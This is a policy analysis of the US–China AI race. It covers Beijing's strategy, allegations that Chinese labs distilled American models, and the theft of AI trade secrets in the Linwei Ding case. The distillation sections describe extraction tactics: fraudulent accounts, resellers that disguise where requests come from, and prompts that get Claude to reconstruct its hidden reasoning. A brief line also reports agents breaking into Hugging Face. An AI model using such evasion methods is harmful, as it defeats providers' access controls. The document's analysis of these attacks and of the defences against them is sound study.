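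DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made a similar complaint in July 2024, when he told the Chinese outlet Waves that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. He also said that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has since suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up just to encounter the risks that American companies are debating, according to Mint's *AI race*. These remarks suggest that Chinese developers are following because they can't yet do anything else, rather than by choice.

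### A bet on spreading AI through industry

Most analysts who work closely with Chinese sources think Beijing is betting on AI adoption. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the Five-Year Plan prioritizes practical applications over an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this pattern to the industry's shortage of resources as well as to government policy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Transformer, says the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

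The bet on adoption suits China's circumstances. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, argues in the same article that it would make no sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital to rely entirely on scale. Adoption, by contrast, draws on China's factories and plentiful industry-specific data.

Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* compares the competition to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other chases hares ends up with nothing. In Graylin's version, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is pursuing alone, while China collects the hares, which are the gains from putting today's AI to use. The analogy assumes that neither country can build superintelligence alone, but Americans who want to race believe that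 one country can, and that it could then take all the gains from using AI as well.

One Chinese school of thought sees adopting AI as partly the same thing as pursuing AGI. Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao both think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, putting robots in factories serves AGI research as well as industrial policy.

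The view that Beijing is aiming at AI adoption would be weaker if the government reserved scarce chips for huge training runs that serve no customers, or kept putting large sums into frontier models while factories failed to use the ones they had. Chinese planners like to compare AI with electricity, but even now that comparison may understate Beijing's interest. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, writes that for Beijing AI is unlike any other general-purpose technology. But *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, finds the Five-Year Plan "remarkably subdued" about AI, given how well Chinese developers are doing. Both judgements can be right if Beijing is enthusiastic about using AI and cautious about what the frontier will bring.

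### A race that Beijing does not announce

A government racing for superintelligence would have good reason to keep quiet, because an announcement would invite tighter chip controls and perhaps sabotage. The public record also includes steps that such a government would take. The Five-Year Plan calls for feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters, and it gives priority to the army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, according to Janes, the defence publisher. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted by MIT FutureTech, says that five years ago Chinese science policymakers were still worried about falling too far behind the United States. Researchers now see the plan as confident.

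Transformer considers centralised compute necessary for a serious state-led AGI project, and reports no concerted move by China's government towards it. The Five-Year Plan provides for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, but the stated purpose is to match supply with demand and cut costs for small companies. The lack of centralisation is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but weaker evidence against a race, because American companies are racing without any central allocation of compute. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues recount, a commission advising Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, but Washington has still left the work mostly to private companies.

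Beijing's refusal to admit the American H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong also seems inconsistent with a race, but the delay it causes is small. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them would add roughly a sixth to the 3.6 million H100s' worth of compute that ChinaTalk's estimate implies Chinese laboratories can use for their most advanced training. By the formula for the lag given earlier, that would save ln(7/6) / ln 15 = 0.06 years, or about three weeks. A government that wanted superintelligence in ten years might well accept a three-week delay to guarantee Huawei a market, but one that expected the contest to be over in two years probably would not.

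Open publication is stronger evidence of the government's aims. The government encourages Chinese laboratories to give their models away, and it would presumably have stopped this if it believed that a few months' lead would decide who ruled the world. There would be much stronger evidence of a secret race if China's best laboratories stopped releasing their strongest models, their senior researchers stopped publishing, and one or two laboratories suddenly had most of the country's chips.

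If the absence of such signs is taken as proof of good secrecy, no evidence could refute the claim. Americans have made similar mistakes before. Minval Politika recalls that in 1957 the US Air Force predicted the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. The estimate was badly wrong. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to *New Yorker* reporting cited by Transformer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans still mistake China's ambitions for achievements. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That seems right, though it could change.

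### A divided policy that a shock could change

Chinese officials differ in how they treat advanced AI. Mint reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and an attempt to hold China back. But in September 2026 China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance against a possible loss of human control.

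In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, went further and warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, jacquesthibs reports. But the article doesn't call for a slowdown, and it may express only the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers also take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article shows that the idea has reached the party's intellectual establishment, but not that Xi believes it.

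Graylin says that the Chinese government can still direct companies when it sees a critical national interest, and that it has recently pushed some laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. But he also describes the laboratories as fierce commercial rivals, and says that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company rose to prominence in January 2025.

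China's government has changed course quickly before. In May 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Go, and in July the State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many observers connect the two, although officials had begun work on the plan earlier. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up to AGI" in a similar way.

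If Chinese policy is one shock away from a race, a large enough shock should visibly change spending or control. Two events in 2026 may have been large enough. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how far ahead an American model could be in cyber operations, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The October guidelines nevertheless continued the existing policy of adoption and risk monitoring. If that policy stays the same after a few more such events, this reading will look doubtful. For now, adoption best describes what Beijing is funding, but the official warnings are a reason not to assume that this will still be true in two years.

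### Why Beijing's beliefs matter

How much Beijing would risk on sabotage or an attack depends on what it believes about superintelligence. Let *V* be China's loss if the United States gains a decisive advantage from superintelligence, *p* the probability the leadership assigns to that happening if China does nothing, and *s* the probability that preventive action would stop it. Acting is worthwhile only if the expected benefit, *p* × *s* × *V*, exceeds the expected harm from retaliation and war. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence to be built will put *p* close to zero and won't risk much.

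The chance of success, *s*, probably falls as *p* rises. Suppose Beijing puts *p* at 5% today and early action would have a 50% chance of success. The expected benefit is 2.5% of *V*. Three years later, American progress has persuaded Xi to put *p* at 50%. But the Americans now have more data centres, better defences and copies of the weights in many places, so the chance of success is only 5%. The expected benefit is still 2.5% of *V*, even though *p* is ten times as high. The numbers are invented, but they show how a government could reasonably decide not to act, at first because it doubted the danger and later because it had no good options left.

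China would also struggle to join the AI race if its government decided to do so late. More money can't speed up chip production much, and Trivium China notes that policymakers will ultimately have to wait for domestic manufacturers to make progress. Stealing a model is faster than building a chip industry, so the first sign of a sudden change of mind in Beijing would probably be more espionage.

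China's aims also depend on which danger its leaders come to believe in. If Xi fears that a superintelligence would obey Washington, he has a reason to race or to sabotage American projects. If he fears that it would obey nobody, a concern raised in *Qiushi*, he would consider a Chinese superintelligence no safer than an American one and have more reason to seek limits on both. Chinese leaders' public remarks about human control fit the second fear better, but a country that is behind would also make such remarks if it wanted its rival to slow down.

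## Training on the outputs of American models

Chinese laboratories can also learn from American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. In September 2026, the US government claimed that distillation was the core of how six Chinese companies develop AI. The public evidence supports a weaker claim, that several of these companies have probably distilled American models on a very large scale. Distillation saves them money and perhaps a few months, but they still have to do most of the work of building a strong model.

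### How distillation works

The developer writes many prompts and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. After discarding the poor answers, the developer trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest token by token, as it would with any other text. The student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher does. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and its size and design can be very different.

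Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described a more exact version in 2015, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃. The training error is

−(0.6 ln *q*₁ + 0.3 ln *q*₂ + 0.1 ln *q*₃),

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Outsiders can't do this with the leading American models, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, because the companies don't reveal the necessary information. A customer sees only the word that the teacher produced. If that was the first word, the error is just −ln *q*₁. Over many answers the two methods push the student in the same direction, but the customer needs far more answers to get there.

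The most useful answers for training include the reasoning that led to them. American companies usually hide most of this reasoning, so distillers try to get the model to write it out. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. It also had Claude grade answers. A developer can use such grades as rewards when training its own model.

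A small academic project shows how cheap the basic procedure is. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. They could then reuse the examples without paying OpenAI again. The project appears in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

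### What the student still has to learn for itself

Distillation is good at passing on style, format and ways of working, such as how to use software tools or break a programming job into steps, but worse at passing on broad knowledge. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. People rated their answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but the models had barely improved on tasks that the examples didn't cover. Adding more examples did little, while starting from a better base model helped a lot. A base model is the product of the first and usually largest stage of training, on trillions of tokens of text.

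Examples of reasoning work better. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek described training an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The resulting model solved 73% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. So distillation can be the better method for a small model if a strong teacher model already exists.

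The student also needs reinforcement learning to match the strongest models. The student attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The attempts must be the student's own because the method works by correcting what the student does. Generating them takes most of the compute, as Interconnects points out, so a distiller still needs chips.

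Distillation helps most at the start of this process. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a hypothetical model with a success rate of one in 1,000, the chance over 64 tries is 6%, so it usually has nothing to learn from. If training on a few thousand examples from a better model first raised its success rate to 5%, the chance would be 96%. This is why even a modest number of such examples can save a lot of computing.

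Developers can manage without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, cites a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to start from. That version's score on the same mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71% during training. The essay argues that the hard part is designing varied tasks and automatic checks that the model can't cheat, and that each company has to do this for itself. Zyphra distils other companies' models too, so its researcher has some interest in playing down the practice.

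DeepSeek's experiment may also have been contaminated. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that its base model might have absorbed some from web pages. Any developer that trains on recent web data has the same problem.

### The accusations from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek publicly in January 2025, soon after R1's release. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Microsoft's security researchers had reportedly seen people they linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service in 2024.

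The accusations became more specific in February 2026. OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

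On 23 April, the White House also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation, in a memorandum issued by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He named no companies (Defense One, 2026). He also conceded that the resulting models do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

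In June, Anthropic made its largest accusation, against Alibaba. It said operators affiliated with the company had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The figures appear in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

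The strongest official claims came on 8 September, when the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning.

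### What the accusers have shown

Anthropic has given the most detail about how it identified the companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched technical records from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. During the campaign, Anthropic launched a new Claude model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The speed and volume of the switch fit Anthropic's explanation well, though an ordinary customer might also switch to a better model.

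Outsiders can't check these records, and SCSP treats the counts as allegations. The records also can't show what a company did with the answers. It may have used some to train a finished model, some in failed experiments, and some for everyday work. The agencies' own account includes MiniMax's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for its own staff. That use isn't distillation, though it may have broken Anthropic's rules.

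Chinese researchers have documented some distillation. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper by researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a small model on plans written by GPT-4o. Papers like these show that the practice is common in China, although they mostly concern small models, not the flagships that worry American officials.

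The September advisory is weaker evidence than its confident tone suggests. The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those 12 include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, but DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to V3 and R1, but even then both American models came out after the period the agencies give. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used for training, though OpenAI published its weights for anyone to use and build on.

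The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 because it appeared too late (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was enough time to add some examples in the last stage of training but hardly enough to make Fable 5 the source of Kimi K3's main abilities. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its architecture and denies that it came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

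The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish, but the charge of "awareness" means only that officials knew what the companies were doing, not that they ordered it. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but contain no instruction to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers recently asked the industry ministry where the boundary lies between ordinary use of foreign models and organised collection of their outputs, which they presumably wouldn't need to ask if they were carrying out a state plan.

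### How much distillation contributes

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese development. Scale is a poor measure of importance unless compared with everything else that goes into a model. Lambert made a rough comparison by assuming that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies his assumption to all four companies for which Anthropic's accusations included figures.

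| Company | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |

These amounts are large for the later stages of training. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, was trained on about 20 billion tokens of examples at the stage where distilled answers are most useful, and he thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. The amounts are small for the first stage. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the company's exchanges with Claude equal at most about half a per cent of that. Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model. These figures exclude exchanges that Anthropic missed and exchanges with other American companies' models.

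Distilled tokens are worth more than average web text, so their share of the total understates their value. They are also cheap. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, far less than the chips and staff a Chinese company would need to develop its own teacher model. Lambert describes distillation as a way of getting more compute. The teacher model runs on American chips, and the Chinese company pays for the answers without buying or smuggling any hardware.

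SCSP plots the gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then rose to about nine by November 2025. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all distilling during the rise. If distillation were the core of Chinese progress, the gap should have narrowed as the campaigns grew. China might have fallen further behind without distillation, and SCSP rightly warns that benchmark scores can't separate its effects from those of Chinese engineering. But the figures don't support the claim that distillation drives the trend.

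The formula for the lag gives another rough check. If China has a tenth of American compute, the formula leaves two to four months for distillation to explain, and none if China has a fifth. The formula is too crude to set a firm limit on the effect of distillation, since Chinese companies could be using it to make up for a weakness that the formula ignores.

People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions but accepts that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

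Almost everyone in this argument has something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also uses the accusations to defend chip controls, arguing that people who didn't know about the training on American outputs would see Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed. Lambert builds open models with synthetic data, which is made in much the same way as the disputed training data. Chinese developers want credit for their own engineering.

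Tighter access to American models provides the best test, and Z.ai may be the first case. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, quotes an anonymous source who blames the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The same source says the new American rule on overseas chips could push the release into 2027.

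Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to VOA that the two causes could be separated by looking at which releases slow down. He expects obstacles to distillation to slow the smaller updates between major releases, which depend on the later stages of training, and a chip shortage to slow the flagships. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model, while its flagship was late. If distillation were the core of Z.ai's work, the update should have been delayed too. One company's record over a few weeks proves little, but regular updates from several Chinese laboratories through 2027 would be strong evidence against the agencies' claim.

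For now, distillation seems to give China a real but replaceable advantage. Chinese companies could instead pay the country's many experts to write solutions to difficult problems, as American companies do through data suppliers such as Scale and Surge, but this costs more and takes longer. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, more severe for independent laboratories than for large technology companies with their own data.

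### Theft, breach of contract or competition

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the September advisory the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) add that the agencies provided no evidence. Fudan University researchers had already described the April memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls, with distillation as the stated reason.

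The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes its weights and lets others build on them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

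Violating such terms is a breach of contract, but American companies have rarely enforced them. Lambert recalls that academics and small American developers worried about the same terms in 2022 and 2023, and that nobody took action against them. Suing a company in China that signed up through false accounts would be even harder.

Training on a model's outputs is not clearly theft under American law. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, and it is unclear whether answers sold to millions of customers qualify. Copyright offers little help, because American law does not protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. Just Security considers a claim of unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act more promising, because the Chinese companies allegedly used fraudulent credentials to get around restrictions. But American prosecutors would have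 little chance of bringing the defendants to court.

Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Elon Musk, who owns a competing laboratory, said Anthropic was guilty of stealing training data "at massive scale". Just Security responds that authors can sue American companies in American courts, and that the Chinese campaigns relied on thousands of false accounts. The distinction is fair, but it implies that the offence is the deception. Learning from a competitor's product is ordinary competition, and it would be hard to accuse a Chinese company of theft if it did so openly, using lawfully obtained answers.

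In Chengdu in July, American officials raised the issue of training on American models' outputs. Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

### Defences and restricted access

American companies can make distillation more expensive without stopping it. They look for unusually repetitive requests and coordinated groups of accounts, check customers' identities and block suspicious users. Distillers respond by using resellers who disguise where requests come from and by replacing blocked accounts with new ones. Account checks do little against distillers who buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with the models, a practice reported in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

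The companies can also make their models' answers less useful to distillers. The security agencies recommend limiting the reasoning shown to suspected distillers, varying its style, or quietly sending their requests to a weaker model. Anthropic introduced further restrictions on the extraction of reasoning in October. Such measures may also harm honest customers, particularly if the company mistakes them for distillers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), a technical paper on one such defence, reviews a decade of research showing that simple models can be copied closely, and larger ones in part, from their answers alone. A defence can therefore increase the number of answers a distiller needs, but competitors will always be able to learn something from a model that is useful to customers.

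A company can prevent distillation completely only by keeping a model to itself. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, Chinese developers without access to a partner's account could not collect its answers, but they could still distil the weaker Claude models on public sale. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will soon stop selling access to its models through programming interfaces, because this is a basic part of the business. He also finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a smaller one can give better results. Withholding the best model may therefore hinder distillers less than it seems.

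A student model can overtake its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and he thinks this was partly because Anthropic had distilled unreleased versions of Opus into Sonnet. But a Chinese company can start distilling an American model only once it is available, and must then collect answers, train its own model on them and improve that model by reinforcement learning. If the American company has a better unreleased model by then, the Chinese model may match the one on sale and still be behind the frontier.

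### Penalties by December 2026

The United States has threatened much more action against distillation than it has taken. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to identify and publicly name companies that distil American models without permission. It would also make officials vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign companies, and would let the president freeze their assets. It still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. The committee's version does not define such distillation as trade-secret theft, an omission that IAPS's think-tank memo *AI Distillation Attacks* describes as a gap.

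In June, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to help protect American models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had listed no company over distillation by mid-October. When Reuters asked about the issue in November, the Commerce Department only referred to earlier statements, including Bessent's. The government appears not to have listed or sanctioned anyone for distillation by early December.

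The United States has held off on sanctions partly because it fears escalation. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held back the announcement to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, a June 2026 Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. China could answer sanctions by restricting minerals that American manufacturers need, some of which the United States has little capacity to replace.

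Putting a company on the Entity List might not stop it from distilling American models. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. If the security agencies are right, the company was still distilling the latest American models a year and a half later.

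## Stealing model weights, methods and designs

Copying an American model's weights gives a thief the model itself, even if its owner has never released it, whereas distillation yields only some of the model's answers. Such a theft would eliminate China's lag at once, but the lag would then start growing again unless China could repeat the theft or build the next model itself. Nobody has shown publicly that China has stolen a frontier model's weights, and American prosecutors have brought cases only over less valuable things.

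### What there is to steal

Whoever copies a model's weights can use all of the model's capabilities without training it, and without the account checks and filters that the owner puts around it. The thief still needs the code that runs the model, engineers who can adapt that code to Chinese chips, and the chips themselves. Stolen weights become outdated when the owner finishes a clearly better model, which now takes American companies a matter of months.

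*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that unreleased models are more valuable to steal than released ones. Outsiders cannot distil them, and they may include specialised models that companies use for AI research. The article also points out that a thief could train smaller, cheaper models on a stolen one. This would work better than ordinary distillation, because someone with the weights can see the model's probabilities for every possible next token, and no company can cut off their access. The smaller model would need fewer chips, though it would probably be less capable than the original.

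A Chinese company that offered a stolen model to customers would risk exposure, because the victim could compare the model's answers with those of the original, but an intelligence service or an army could use it in secret.

Training methods stay useful for longer than weights, because they improve every model that the thief builds afterwards. Some can be stated in a sentence, so an employee can steal them by remembering them. Suppose a stolen method helps as much as having 25% more chips, like the technique that Moonshot published. By the lag formula given earlier, it saves ln 1.25 / ln 15 = 0.08 years, or about one month. The thief keeps that gain for as long as the method would otherwise have stayed secret.

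Stealing every American method may not save China much more than a few months. A year's secrecy adds five months to China's lag, and stealing the methods immediately would cancel that delay. But China's measured lag suggests that methods already spread almost at once, so theft can't save much time unless it is one of the reasons they spread so quickly.

Designs for chips, and for the systems that link them, stay useful for several years, because companies take years to develop a chip and then use it for years more. But China's main problem is manufacturing, and stolen chip designs wouldn't give its factories the lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory they lack. Designs for whole systems would probably help more, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer would be useful to Huawei whoever made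 the chips.

Knowledge of a rival's plans requires no chips. In November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Reuters reported that the company had a promising internal project called Q*. A competitor with a source inside OpenAI might have learned enough to start similar work that year. Such knowledge loses most of its value once the rival announces the product. A government could also use inside knowledge to find out how far ahead the rival's unreleased models are, which it can't learn from public benchmarks.

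### One theft, with a fifth of the chips

Suppose the United States has 1.6 million H100s available to run its best model and China has a fifth as many, 320,000. If each copy of the model needs 16 chips, the United States can run 100,000 copies. If Chinese agents steal the weights, China can run 20,000 copies and do about a fifth as much work with them.

The difference matters most if both countries use the copies for AI research. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for the same experiments. If the speed of research grew with the square root of the number of copies, the United States, with five times as many copies, would still do research about 2.2 times as fast as China.

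The gap in quality also reopens. Suppose China's own laboratories are seven months behind, the frontier advances steadily, and the stolen model doesn't help them build better ones. On the day of the theft, China's best model matches the frontier. A month later, that model is a month behind. After seven months, China's laboratories have built a model as good as the stolen one, and the lag is seven months again.

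| Thefts | China's average lag over a year |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| One | 5 months |
| One every six months | 3 months |
| One every three months | 1.5 months |

The table assumes that China can use each model the day it steals it. If adapting each model took two months, stealing one every three months would leave China an average of 3.5 months behind.

A stolen model would give China a lasting gain only if it improved Chinese research. Suppose it made Chinese laboratories 20% faster. They would match the stolen model after 5.8 months instead of seven, which would permanently shorten their lag behind the frontier to 5.8 months. These numbers are invented, but if the gain from one theft is about this small, keeping up would probably require continuing access. A single theft may be enough to gain a particular ability for a short time, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software.

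### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of American AI technology for use in China involved chips and systems. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its custom networking hardware, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips into a supercomputer. None of the reports on the case mentions model weights.

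While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. In November 2023 he circulated a document that claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He also applied to a Chinese government programme that recruits technical talent.

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them for the benefit of a foreign government. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury took three hours. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit China's government.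 But he upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts Ding's fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions reinstated, and Ding is appealing his conviction for theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

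Accounts of the Ding case from before August are now misleading. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced a verdict that has since been partly overturned. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a policy brief that favours a tougher line on China, described Ding as working with Chinese intelligence officers. The August ruling does not support this. In it, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, although at sentencing he called it "systematic" and "brazen".

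The US government responded much more strongly to Ding's theft than it has to distillation. On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three related companies. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan early funding in return for a stake, but MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened "necessary measures" and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets. MiraclePlus has backed several promising Chinese companies, so Ding's theft may do the Chinese industry more harm than good.

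### Other cases, and what the courts don't see

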